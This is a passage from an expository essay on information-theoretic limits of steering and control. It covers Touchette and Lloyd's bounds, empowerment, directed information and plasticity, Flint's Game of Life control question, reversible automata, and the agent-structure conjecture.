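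| Digits seen | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The first digit removes an extra 0.09 bits and the last removes an extra 2.83. With strings of 100 digits, the last digit would remove about 50 extra bits, because the first 99 leave two possible strings and the player can't reliably match the right one until seeing the hundredth. The total still satisfies the theorem, because the player has observed 100 bits by then.

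We can also use the theorem to test whether a system uses information. In the milder game, a player who guesses blindly can remove at most 1 bit of entropy (ΔH_open). If a player reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, their guesses must therefore carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the strings. This estimate is low, since the player actually sees four digits. We can raise it by giving the same player only strings that end in 1. They then match every time and remove 4 bits, which implies at least 3 bits of information. In the harsher game, where a wrong guess scrambles the string and the blind maximum is 0, the same trial implies all 4. A hostile environment makes a better test because blind luck and the environment itself account for less of the player's success.

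We can't make the opposite inference. A player who sees all five digits and always names the string with every digit flipped has 5 bits of information but never matches a single digit.

### Correcting errors along the way

Steering usually involves more than flipping a bit. Suppose a room's temperature deviates from the target by a random amount with a standard deviation of one degree, and the thermometer's error has the same standard deviation. If a controller corrects by the full measured deviation, it replaces the deviation with the thermometer's error, leaving the uncertainty unchanged. If it corrects by half the measured deviation, the variance falls by half. This removes 0.5 bits of entropy, which equals the information the reading gives about the deviation. Touchette and Lloyd derive the best correction for any ratio of the two variances, assuming that the deviation and the measurement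 error both follow a bell curve.

In a chaotic system, a controller needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. In the earlier example, a number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and drops its whole-number part. Each step doubles the range of values the number could have, so a controller that cannot observe the number loses one bit of information about it per step. To keep the number inside a small interval, the controller has to learn at least one new bit about it at every step.

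Touchette and Lloyd tested this reasoning on the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaos. They simulated about 10,000 trajectories at each of four target points, where the uncertainty grew by 0.25 to 0.79 bits per step. The controller measured each position with limited precision and made small corrections. With a sensor that rounded positions to a grid, it kept the trajectories within intervals only slightly wider than the theoretical minimum. With a sensor whose errors followed a bell curve, it did clearly worse, but it could have done better by weighting the readings as in the thermometer example.

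This matters for steering at a distance because small errors in a chaotic system have more steps to grow when the target is further in the future. Someone who wants the doubling number to end in a chosen half after 49 steps can either start out knowing roughly fifty of its binary digits or learn roughly one digit per step and keep correcting the number. Similarly, few event planners could predict on the 1st everything that might go wrong by the 30th, so they check the replies and find another caterer if the first cancels.

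The basic theorem covers a single action, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) treats repeated actions separately. Touchette and Lloyd's version for repeated actions counts only information the controller didn't already have from earlier observations, so the planner gains nothing by reading the same forecast twice. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis beyond entropy to convex cost functions, which penalise large errors.

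### Outputs that look like coin tosses

The flipped bit example also shows that counting an optimiser's outputs can be misleading. The short calculation below isn't in Touchette and Lloyd's papers.

The reference controller tosses a coin to decide whether to flip the bit. The perfect controller flips the bit whenever it is 1, which also happens at random half the time. Taken alone, its actions have the same distribution as the coin tosses, so their KL divergence from the reference is 0 bits. But the target is always 0 under the perfect controller and 0 only half the time under the reference, a divergence of 1 bit. The divergence therefore appears to increase from the controller to the target, which the theorem about distance rules out.

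The theorem still holds because the actions alone don't form a proper layer. The bit's original state affects the target without going through the action, so the first layer must include both the state and the action. In the reference, each of the four combinations of state and action has probability 1/4. With the perfect controller, only two of them occur (0 and leave, 1 and flip), each with probability 1/2. The divergence is therefore 1 bit at both the first layer and the target, so it doesn't increase.

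More generally, if the reference controller ignores the state and the state's own distribution is the same in both cases, the first layer contains

D(P(X, C) ‖ Q(X, C)) = D(P(C) ‖ Q(C)) + I(X; C)

The bits at the target can't exceed this sum. With the sensor that is right 90% of the time, the actions still look like coin tosses and contribute 0 bits, while the mutual information contributes 0.531. The target is 0 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, which also comes to 0.531 bits. Like Touchette and Lloyd's formula, this one has a blind part and an observed part, but it works for any reference distribution that meets the two conditions. *Do-Divergence* presents a related theorem about a demon's observations, actions and policy. That theorem doesn't depend on physical entropy, so it also applies to systems with irreversible dynamics.

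If the planner held a party every month and always chose the dry Saturday out of two, a list of the chosen dates would look random. Someone would have to compare the list with weather records to find the optimisation.

### Empowerment

How much could a system influence a target if it tried? Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005 and called it empowerment. If a system takes n actions A₁, …, Aₙ and its sensor then reads S, its empowerment is

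max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions. Information theorists call this the capacity of a channel, here the channel from the actions to the later sensor reading. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two simplest cases. If the actions make no difference to the sensor, empowerment is zero. If the system can bring about any of N distinguishable readings at will, its empowerment is log₂ N bits.

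A robot on an endless grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. After five steps it can be in any of the 61 cells that are at most five moves away, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, it can reach only 11 cells, which gives 3.46 bits. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions in both places, but many of them lead to the same cell. The robot achieves the full 5.93 bits on the open grid only if it chooses its actions so that all 61 cells are equally likely. If it chose each move at random, it would achieve less because it would end up near the start too often.

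| Steps | Open grid: cells | Open grid: bits | Corridor: cells | Corridor: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 11 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 21 | 4.39 |
| 30 | 1,861 | 10.86 | 61 | 5.93 |

The number of steps n acts as a distance in time, since a larger n means a later sensor reading. But it also gives the robot more actions, which is why empowerment grows in the table. To isolate the effect of distance, we have to keep the actions fixed and delay the reading. If the robot makes five moves and then waits for twenty-five steps, its position still carries up to 5.93 bits about the moves, because nothing on this grid disturbs it. Noise would reduce this information. Suppose a system's only action is to set the bit at the start of the earlier chain of noisy copies. Its empowerment over each copy equals the information that the copy holds about a fair coin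 toss, because setting the bit by a fair coin toss maximizes the information that reaches the copy. For the tenth copy, this is only 0.008 bits.

### The sensor determines the target

Empowerment depends on what the sensor reads. If the robot on the open grid could read only its east–west position, it would have 11 possible readings after five steps, and its empowerment would fall from 5.93 bits to 3.46, the same as in the corridor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explicitly uses the sensor to select the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

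In the original definition, the sensor belongs to the agent. According to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, empowerment is meant to measure both how much an agent influences its environment and how much of that influence it can perceive. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but whose sensors don't register where the box is. The box may end up anywhere in the room, but this doesn't count towards the robot's empowerment.

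This doesn't suit Wentworth's proposal, in which a system may steer things it never sees again. Suppose the planner sends the invitations, moves abroad on the 2nd and hears nothing more. The party takes place because of what they did, but they may perceive no sign of it on the 30th. However, the sensor doesn't have to be part of the agent for the mathematics to work. We can place an imaginary sensor at the target and ask how much the planner's actions on the 1st could determine its reading on the 30th. If the sensor detects only whether there is a party, the planner's potential influence on it is at most 1 bit.

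### What a system could do and what it does

Empowerment measures capacity rather than steering, because the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum needn't be one the system ever uses. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the power of a human working beside a robot, uses the maximising distribution only to score the human's situation. The formula also contains no goal, so a robot with no program for choosing its moves has the same 5.93 bits as one looking for its charging station, provided that both can carry out the same moves.

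Using the full capacity would even prevent steering. A robot that makes all 61 cells equally likely creates 5.93 bits of mutual information between its moves and its final position, but it applies no optimisation relative to a reference in which all 61 cells are equally likely. A robot that always goes to the charging station four cells away applies 5.93 bits of optimisation relative to the same reference, although its moves share no information with its final position, because that position is certain.

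The two figures agree because of a standard theorem about channel capacity. If the reference is the distribution of sensor readings that results when the actions achieve the maximum, the theorem implies that no sequence of actions fixed in advance can apply more bits of optimisation to the sensor than the system's empowerment, and that some sequences apply exactly that many. Empowerment is then the upper limit on open-loop steering, in which the actions are fixed in advance. Whether this limit is high or low, a system may fall far short of it or reach it every time.

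The ceiling doesn't hold for closed-loop control. Suppose the controller of the flipped bit must choose its action without knowing the bit's value. A fair bit remains fair whether or not it is flipped, so the action shares no information with the result and the empowerment is 0. But a controller that sees the bit first can set it to 0 every time. The original measure doesn't capture this control because it averages over the possible states of the world before calculating the effect of an action. We can avoid the problem by calculating empowerment separately for each starting state, which gives 1 bit here, or by letting the agent observe as it acts.

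### Directed information

In a two-way exchange, ordinary mutual information doesn't show who influences whom. If somebody carries an umbrella on the day after every rainy day, the umbrella and the weather share a lot of information, though the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Massey (1990) addressed this with directed information, which for actions A and observations O is

I(A₁…ₙ → O₁…ₙ) = ∑ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

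Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the latest observation, given the earlier observations. If each day's rain is independent of the last, the sum is zero for the umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't help predict today's weather once we know the past weather. The information from observations to actions has a similar formula, and the two quantities always add up to the total mutual information.

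In 2011, Capdepuy redefined empowerment as the largest directed information that any agent could create, including agents that respond to what they observe. In the flipped-bit example, empowerment is then 1 bit, because an agent that has seen the bit can choose either result. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents this definition alongside Klyubin's and a more recent one from *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025).

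Massey's formula requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Abel and colleagues wanted to measure the influence of actions in any period on observations in any other. Their generalised directed information, for actions from time a to b and observations from time c to d, is

I(A_{a:b} → O_{c:d}) = ∑ I(A_a, …, A_{min(b,i)}; Oᵢ | A₁, …, A_{a−1}, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from the later of a and c up to d. Conditioning on everything that happened before the first window removes common causes. If an earlier action determined both a later action and a later observation, the formula won't mistake this for influence of the one on the other.

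The measure can miss steering at a distance even when it uses separate windows, with actions on the 1st and observations on the 30th, because the formula also conditions on all the observations in between. If thirty acceptances arrive on the 2nd, seeing thirty guests on the 30th reveals little more about what the planner did, so the measure is close to zero even though the planner has filled the room. It counts only what the latest observation newly reveals, whereas Wentworth's proposal concerns everything that has survived. We could reduce the problem by counting only readings of the target itself as observations.

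The result also depends on which observations are included. Abel and colleagues present Klyubin's measure as a special case of theirs, but their proof uses all the observations up to step n, while Klyubin's definition uses only the last. On the open grid, five successive positions reveal every move the robot made, so the result is 11.6 bits instead of the 5.93 given by the last position alone. About half of the 11.6 bits describe the robot's route rather than its final position.

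### Influencing and being influenced

Abel and colleagues use the same quantity in the opposite direction to define plasticity, the extent to which an agent's observations influence its actions. A music box has none, because it plays the same notes whatever happens around it. They model the agent as a function from the history so far to probabilities for the next action, and the environment as a function from the history to probabilities for the next observation. Swapping "action" and "observation" turns each function into the other, so an agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment over the agent, and the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's moves is by definition Bob's susceptibility to Alice's moves. If Alice has more chips, she can place more kinds of bet, which increases both her influence and Bob's susceptibility.

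They also speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. I doubt this works without a further condition. Because of the symmetry, if a system has both when it interacts with its environment, the environment does too, and would also be an agent. The rock would also qualify, since it responds to sunlight and slightly warms the air around it, which in turn affects the rock. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by many of the same researchers, lists having a goal as a separate condition, and neither empowerment nor plasticity requires a goal.

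Their second main result is a trade-off. For a given agent and environment and a given pair of windows,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where m is the smaller of two amounts: the most information that the actions in their window could carry, and the most that the observations in theirs could carry. The proof takes two steps. The information flowing in the two directions adds up to a single mutual information, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either side. If an agent and its environment exchange ten binary actions and ten binary observations, and 7 bits flow from the agent to the environment, at most 3 can flow back.

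The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can only watch. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse learns nothing from the light it didn't already know from its own actions. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time.

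The trade-off is compatible with Touchette and Lloyd's result that more observation allows more steering, because "empowerment" in this inequality means the information that flows from one agent's actions to its observations, not the most that any agent could send. For the perfect controller of the flipped bit, the observation completely determines the action, so its plasticity is 1 bit. The result is always 0, so once we know what the controller observed, its action gives no further information about the result, and its empowerment is 0 bits. The environment therefore has all the influence on the controller that the inequality allows, yet the controller still steers the bit perfectly.

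## Can a small region steer a large one? The test in cellular automata

The party planner steers one room on one evening. Given enough time, a system that starts small might steer far more, depending on the laws of its world. Cellular automata are convenient for studying this because their laws can be written in a few lines. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time according to the same local rule.

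In John Conway's Game of Life, an on cell stays on at the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. An off cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Some small patterns travel under these rules. The best known is the glider, which moves diagonally by one cell every four steps. People have built computers inside Life using gliders as signals.

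### The control question

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, imagines a grid with 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. Someone chooses the state of every cell in a corner of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the area. The remaining cells start in random states that the person doesn't see beforehand. Flint asks whether the person can set up the corner so that after 10⁶⁰ steps the whole grid resembles a giant smiley face.

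No pattern in the corner could succeed with every random filling. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the filling might happen to put a copy of the corner, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner and leave the rest empty. The grid would then stay symmetric under this rotation forever, so it could never become a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore asks for success with at least 99% of the random fillings, though his appendix suggests 1%.

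The result also needs only to be close to the target. The corner has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible settings and the grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, so for any given filling, most states can't be reached. Some states of Life have no predecessor. Flint adds that the target should have a short description, as a smiley face does.

One way to succeed might be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors, hypotheses about its surroundings and the smiley face as its goal. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that gains control of a region much larger than itself must do so in essentially this way, through perception, cognition and action like an AI's. He requires that the pattern be able to produce any simple shape, to exclude things like an exploding star, which also affects a large region. If the hypothesis is true, he suggests, we could define AI by this power over a large region, without having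 to identify inputs and outputs. He calls this power influence, but it is steering, because it brings about a chosen target.

Life is a difficult environment for such a machine because the known computers there break if almost any on cell switches off, and a large machine can move only by rebuilding itself somewhere else. A commenter added that gliders travel as fast as the machine's own signals, so the machine couldn't sense a glider in time to block it. Flint replied that signals in a brain are much slower than light. People still learn from light because they measure photons in large numbers and don't need to intercept each one.

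### Must the pattern be an AI?

The commenter itaibn0 thought that a much simpler machine might be enough. The random region soon settles into what Life hobbyists call ash, scattered small patterns that stand still or repeat. Ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a method that clears one part of it should work on the rest. Finding the method may take great intelligence, but a designer can find it in advance and hard-code it.

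Rival AIs in the random region would make the task harder, but they are unlikely to arise. Oscar Cunningham, who knows the Life hobbyists' work, gave the rule of thumb that we can expect a particular pattern of n cells somewhere in a random area of A cells if n is less than log₂ A, since the pattern has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ at each position. Flint's grid has 10⁶⁰ cells, so the limit is about 199 cells, which covers any pattern that fits into a 14-by-14 square. An intelligent pattern of a billion cells would need a grid of about 2^(10⁹) cells.

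Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread out fairly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged all of it would seem to need something like an AI. If an unintelligent pattern can do the same in Life, he wanted to know which feature of our physics makes the difference. If unintelligent machines could do it in our universe too, he would rather study those than AI, because he cares about intelligence for its capacity to direct the future. Itaibn0 answered that our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable for dealing with this variety. A random Life grid has little structure between the scale of its small debris and the scale at which it looks uniform.

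The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the rules and the statistics of the grid are simple and known beforehand, so the machine has nothing to learn. She argued that an AI would have to reach the target while also learning the automaton's rules or detecting patterns in the starting state. For example, the rest of the grid could come from a distribution that favours patterns short programs can generate. This seems a better test of the hypothesis, because the designer could no longer prepare for one known kind of debris. It also adds a learning requirement, which a reviewer found missing from Flint's earlier essay on optimising systems.

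Richard Ngo gave trees and bacteria as examples of things that started small and have radically reshaped the Earth without an intelligent controller. Flint accepted the examples and sees no difference in kind between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs in this respect. He contrasts them all with rocks, armchairs and the self-driving cars of the time. Ngo replied that only some of the first group are intelligent, so Flint must be using "AI" in a very unusual sense. Flint said he would happily call a robot an AI if it gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium, and that he had almost named his idea "the life hypothesis".

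This defence removes much of the hypothesis's content, because if growing like a bacterium is enough, the hypothesis no longer predicts that a successful pattern has anything like a mind. Another commenter thought the requirement about shapes already ruled out trees as a counterexample. Trees spread, but nobody knows how to alter a seed so that it grows into a forest shaped like a smiley face.

### Robust and retargetable patterns

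*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes this requirement more precise. As before, a pattern is robust if it reaches its target from every context in a given set. One example is the eater, a small stationary pattern that absorbs gliders. If the context contains only gliders heading towards the eater, the board eventually contains only the eater.

A pattern p is retargetable for a set of goals if there is a set of contexts C such that, for each goal, a small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for that goal within C. The post's example is a glider gun, which fires a steady stream of gliders in one direction. There are four goals, one for each quadrant of the board around the gun, and each is met when a glider appears in that quadrant. Turning the gun by 90, 180 or 270 degrees switches it from one goal to another. C contains all arrangements of stationary patterns that don't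 overlap with the gun or any of its four possible lines of fire. Whichever way the gun is turned, it meets the corresponding goal in every context in C, so it is retargetable for all four goals.

Turning the gun is a small change if we measure it by the length of its description, but a large one if we count the cells it alters.

The post also suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict. A computer in Life is retargetable because changing the input on its tape changes its output. For the same reason, it isn't robust to anything that alters that input, such as a stray glider hitting the tape.

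In these terms, the control question is whether a pattern can be robust for the smiley face in 99% of random fillings, and Flint's hypothesis is about patterns that are also retargetable to other simple pictures. Itaibn0's cleaning machine could be both, because its designer could store the picture in a protected memory and use the same cleaning routine for every picture. So the requirement about shapes excludes exploding stars, and probably trees, but not a hard-coded machine.

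### Clearing the debris

Life hobbyists had worked on clearing space long before Flint's post. Callahan (1994), in *Louis Howell's question of block clearing in life (simple solution)*, offered a way, under some assumptions, to destroy a single randomly placed block (a stationary square of four cells). He thought clearing space in general was probably harder than he had believed.

Itaibn0 ran experiments on this years before the exchange with Flint and reported them, as itaibn, in the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*. In each experiment, a script fired gliders along a single line into a long random strip that had settled into ash. With 200 or 1,000 steps between gliders, they cleared a narrow path, in some runs 10,000 cells long. With 30 or 100 steps between gliders, they didn't seem to clear one. At intervals of 200 steps, it took about 20 gliders to lengthen the path by one cell.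 At this rate, a path across Flint's grid would take about 4 × 10³³ steps, far fewer than the 10⁶⁰ available.

Widening the path is harder. Further tests showed that alternating between two neighbouring lines didn't widen it, although it had seemed to at first. In 2021, Cunningham fired gliders along twenty neighbouring lines, hoping to make a path twenty cells wide, but got a "stalagmite" of ash. Another commenter had seen the same result.

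All of these streams are open-loop control, because the gliders keep coming regardless of what they hit. An eater in the way can absorb them indefinitely. Closed-loop control is difficult in Life because a machine can detect what is in the ash only by sending something into it, and the collision may create more debris. One participant in the thread proposed a machine that would set off a small reaction next to each place that has to be clear, and start building only if a glider came back on time. Even this could fail, since some arrangements of debris would send back a false signal.

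The cleaner doesn't have to work every time if it can also copy itself. Suppose each attempt to clear a plot and build a copy either adds one machine or destroys one. The number of machines then grows on average if more than half the attempts succeed. With a success rate of 51%, a million machines become 1,020,000 after one round.

In a comment about experiments from October 2021, Dave Greene, a Life expert, wrote that a workable cleaner looked much more likely than it had a year earlier, though nobody had fully proven the method. He thought it might be reliable enough to build the smiley face more than 99% of the time. The control question is still open, but the designs under discussion use fixed routines and, at most, very crude sensing. If one of them works, Flint's hypothesis is false for Life unless we count such a machine as an AI.

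### How reversible laws limit steering

Life's rule can remove some disorder on its own, because many different states lead to the same next state. A lone on cell, for instance, vanishes in one step and leaves no trace. For this reason, another commenter thought an ash-clearing machine was probably possible.

The fundamental laws of our physics are reversible, which means that different states always lead to different later states. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out under Flint's post that in a reversible world the task must be impossible on average. We can work out how far out of reach it is. Take a reversible automaton with two states per cell and a grid and corner of the same sizes. For a fixed corner there are 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) random fillings, and each leads to a different final state. If 99% of them are to end in the target set, then

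size of target set ≥ 0.99 × 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰)

The corner can therefore narrow the 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states by only about 10⁴⁰ bits, one for each of its cells. Even a very faint picture takes far more. If the dark parts of the face cover a tenth of the grid and have 60% of their cells on instead of 50%, the picture takes about 0.03 bits per dark cell, or 3 × 10⁵⁷ bits in total, so no pattern in the corner could produce this picture, however intelligent the pattern is.

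In Life, choosing the corner's contents instead of filling it at random also contributes at most 10⁴⁰ bits. The rule can narrow the possibilities much further by merging states, as the number machine did when it turned a small push into a larger fall in entropy.

People can tidy rooms in a reversible world because their surroundings aren't completely random. One commenter noted that the same material can rarely be both the "canvas" that an agent puts in order and the fuel that takes up the disorder. Cunningham suggested an automaton called Critters for a version of the test with reversible laws, and noted that a self-replicator there would need food. To pose the control question in such a world, we would have to specify how much order the surroundings contain at the start.

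### Steering a region from outside

In 2010, Dominik Janzing posed a related problem in which the surroundings steer the region. An automaton is physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, someone can arrange the cells outside so that they carry out the transformation. Schaeffer (2014), in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, defines this precisely. An outside arrangement φ implements the function f in time T if, for every possible content x of the region,

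(x inside, φ outside) → (f(x) inside, anything outside) after T steps

For example, f might rotate the contents of a 5-by-5 square by 90 degrees. The same φ has to work for every x, so the machinery outside the square has to detect what is in it.

This is impossible in Life. If the region contains a single on cell far from the edge, the cell vanishes before any signal from outside can reach it, and the region is then identical to one that started empty. So irreversibility makes it easier to erase whatever is in a region, but harder to do anything that depends on what was there.

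Reversibility alone is not enough either. Norman Margolus's reversible automaton, which imitates colliding billiard balls and can compute, allows walls that nothing can penetrate or destroy, so machinery outside a walled box can neither read nor change its contents.

Schaeffer constructed the first automaton proven to be physically universal. Its "on" cells behave like particles that move diagonally and interact only when exactly three of them meet in a two-by-two block. The number of particles never changes, and the rule is reversible. Any particles in the region soon fly out of it in four groups. The surrounding machinery intercepts them and calculates backwards to reconstruct the region's original contents. It then applies the desired transformation f, calculates backwards again to compute which particles would produce the result, and sends them in. Salo and Törmä constructed a version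 on a line in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015).

In his blog post about the result, *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Schaeffer's supervisor, Aaronson, explains why he wants more than the ability to compute. Almost any interesting set of laws allows computers, though they may be "eggheads" that can search for mathematical counterexamples but can't build a shelter or detect what is about to hit them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) describes a related example, an automaton that can run any computation but can't sustain non-trivial self-replication, so a cleaner that has to copy itself would be impossible there.

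Physical universality doesn't guarantee robust steering. The outside machinery can be much larger than the region, and its designer sets every cell exactly. Aaronson says that Schaeffer's construction is wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise. The result also doesn't last, because any finite collection of particles eventually flies apart.

Flint considers the possibility of AI a deep property of physics, comparable to the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. But a chain reaction needs enough fuel in one place, and steering in a reversible world similarly needs suitable surroundings. Under Schaeffer's rule, any transformation of a finite region is possible if someone arranges the surroundings, but drawing the smiley face from a small corner is impossible if the surroundings are random.

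## Does steering at a distance require a world model and search?

Flint's hypothesis about the Game of Life is that a small pattern can take control of a large region only by working much as an AI does. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked a similar question that isn't limited to cellular automata, which is whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. In 2022, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for an answer to Wentworth's version of this question. If a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, does it very probably contain a model of the world and a process that searches for plans? "Very probably" means that the probability approaches 1 as the system grows larger or optimises more strongly. If the answer is yes, anyone who sees a system steering distant things can infer roughly how it works inside.

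### What counts as a model and as a search

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth describes both the world model and the search process as modules. The search process takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. Nothing else passes between the search and the rest of the system, so the goal and the plan form a Markov blanket around the search. Wentworth doesn't specify how the search works. It needn't list possible actions and evaluate each one, which he calls brute-force search.

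The world model has its own Markov blanket. It takes in observations, and the search can run queries on it, though Wentworth doesn't specify what form the queries take. The goal probably also refers to the model. If the planner's goal is a full living room on the 30th, the goal refers to the living room as the planner's model represents it. The blankets only need to hold statistically. A cosmic ray may alter someone's memory without passing through their senses, but it carries no useful information, so the module remains intact.

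The claim is about the inside of a system, so a proof that a system behaves as if it had these parts does not count for Wentworth. A second planner could carry a table listing what the first planner would do for every possible sequence of replies, cancellations and weather reports. Both would fill the room equally reliably, and no guest could tell them apart. But the second planner would not search, and the table would be useless if the goal changed from a party to a funeral.

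Wentworth also asks for a framework that can represent the everyday world. He rejects frameworks in which the system sees the complete state of its environment or the environment has only a few states.

He would accept a proof in any framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out every such framework. He expects someone to model agents as arbitrary computer programs and then cite Rice's theorem, which limits what a general procedure can determine about a program's behaviour. This wouldn't persuade him, because neither real agents nor their environments are arbitrary programs. A disproof would have to work in environments with realistic structure, such as a finite signal speed. He wants it to generalise like Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one system of arithmetic but which carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

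The asymmetry makes sense for a claim about our world, but it also makes the conjecture hard to refute. Flint asked whether one system that steers without a model or planning would be enough to refute it. Wentworth answered that it could be, though he might instead conclude that the problem description had left something out.

### Five possible counterexamples

Flint then offered several candidates, including a nuclear bomb, which reliably flattens distant buildings without planning anything. The requirement of a small target set should exclude it, because there are vastly more ways to arrange a city's bricks as rubble than as houses. As Eigil Rischel noted in the discussion, "high entropy" basically means a large part of the state space. But this excludes the bomb only if we count states. If we compare the result with what would have happened without the bomb, rubble is extremely improbable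 and the bomb scores many bits, as the shaken marble did when one slot had been nearly certain. Adam Jermyn suggested also requiring that the actions fit the starting situation. That excludes the bomb under either measure, since it does the same thing wherever it is.

A pathogen may steer a large population into coughing, and the relevant condition here is robustness. Jermyn argued that a pathogen that doesn't evolve will fail once people develop immunity or vaccines. By this argument, such a pathogen fails the robustness condition if the range of circumstances includes a population that develops defenses over years, but not if we watch for only one winter. If the pathogen does evolve, the question becomes whether natural selection has a world model and does search.

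Flint's next example is a computer that waits a day and then runs a prepared script to take over other machines through an unknown security flaw. Rischel thought it too improbable to count, because hardly any initial states of a computer include such a script. To make one likely, we have to include the programmer, who has a world model. Flint replied that hardly any arrangements of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms include a programmer either. The script is far simpler than a human, so it is more likely to form by chance. This answers Rischel's argument as stated. But we can still exclude the script because it isn't robust. Jermyn pointed out that it stops working once someone patches the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another flaw.

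Natural selection is harder to exclude, and none of the three conditions (a small target, robustness and a reasonable probability of arising) clearly does so. A species that spreads from one place and alters every environment it colonises steers distant places, slowly but robustly. Jermyn found this case the most confusing. An organism's DNA resembles a world model because it is adapted to the world, and mate choice resembles planning only one generation ahead, but he suspected that world models and planning might not be the right concepts here.

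Flint made the case clearer with a hypothetical computer that sends out simple robots every day and builds the next day's robots by copying the most successful ones with variations. Nobody could easily point to its world model. Suppose the computer now collects video from the robots, learns to predict how any given robot program would perform, and searches for programs that it predicts will do well. This version obviously has a world model and a search, but they were added to speed up a process that already worked.

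The last counterexample disputes the conclusion rather than exploiting a loophole in the premise. Flint describes a planner that starts with some plan and repeats three steps:

- Draw a few possible world models at random.
- Score how well each one fits the data.
- Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each of them, giving more weight to those with high scores.

The planner then discards the models and draws new ones. It works because the slope of an average equals the average of the slopes. If a is the plan, w a possible world and u the value of the result, then

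∇ₐ E[u(a, w)] = E[∇ₐ u(a, w)]

An ordinary planner first calculates each world's probability, then uses the left side to improve the plan. Flint's planner estimates the right side from a few samples at a time. After enough steps it should reach the same plan, usually with more computation, but its memory would contain no representation of what it believes.

In this simple form, the planner arguably still meets Wentworth's definition. The routine that draws and scores the models takes in observations and passes only weighted adjustments to the plan, so it could count as a module that stores no conclusions. Flint suspects he could entangle the two routines until there was no objective way to separate them. He thinks it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep them apart. For both the planner and the robots, limited time would explain the structure better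 than steering does.

### Dovetail's attempt at a precise statement

*Agent structure problem*, from Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, calls the question a "pre-formal conjecture". Dovetail's page *Agent* lists the five parts of its model of agents: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism such as search that chooses actions. The page also gives an informal argument for the world model. Any fixed sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment makes them worse in some other. A system that succeeds in a wide variety of environments must therefore be using information about which one it is in, which requires some kind of model.

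Touchette and Lloyd's theorem shows that a controller needs information about its target to steer it better than a blind controller can. But a table of responses can supply that information as well as a model can, so the last step does not follow.

Altair's formal version tries to deal with such tables. A policy and an environment, each with its own internal state, exchange one bit in each direction at every step. We run every policy for t steps in every environment of some large class, and keep those that fall short of ideal performance by at most δ. The class has to be varied, because in a world of mazes without loops a policy can succeed just by following the left wall. A complete table for a hundred steps would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows, one for each possible sequence of observations so far, so we can remove it by limiting the policy's description to n bits. The hoped-for theorem is

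struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where struct(π) grades the agent structure of policy π from 0 to 1, and ε shrinks towards zero as the trials get longer and the performance gets closer to ideal. Distance could come in by making performance depend on more and more remote parts of the environment.

This is a template for a theorem. It can't be proved or disproved until someone defines struct and chooses the performance measure and the class of environments. The template also takes the boundary between policy and environment as given, so it doesn't address the problem of finding the agent. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that its problems lack well-defined success criteria. Existing proofs concern narrower questions.

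### Regulators and their models

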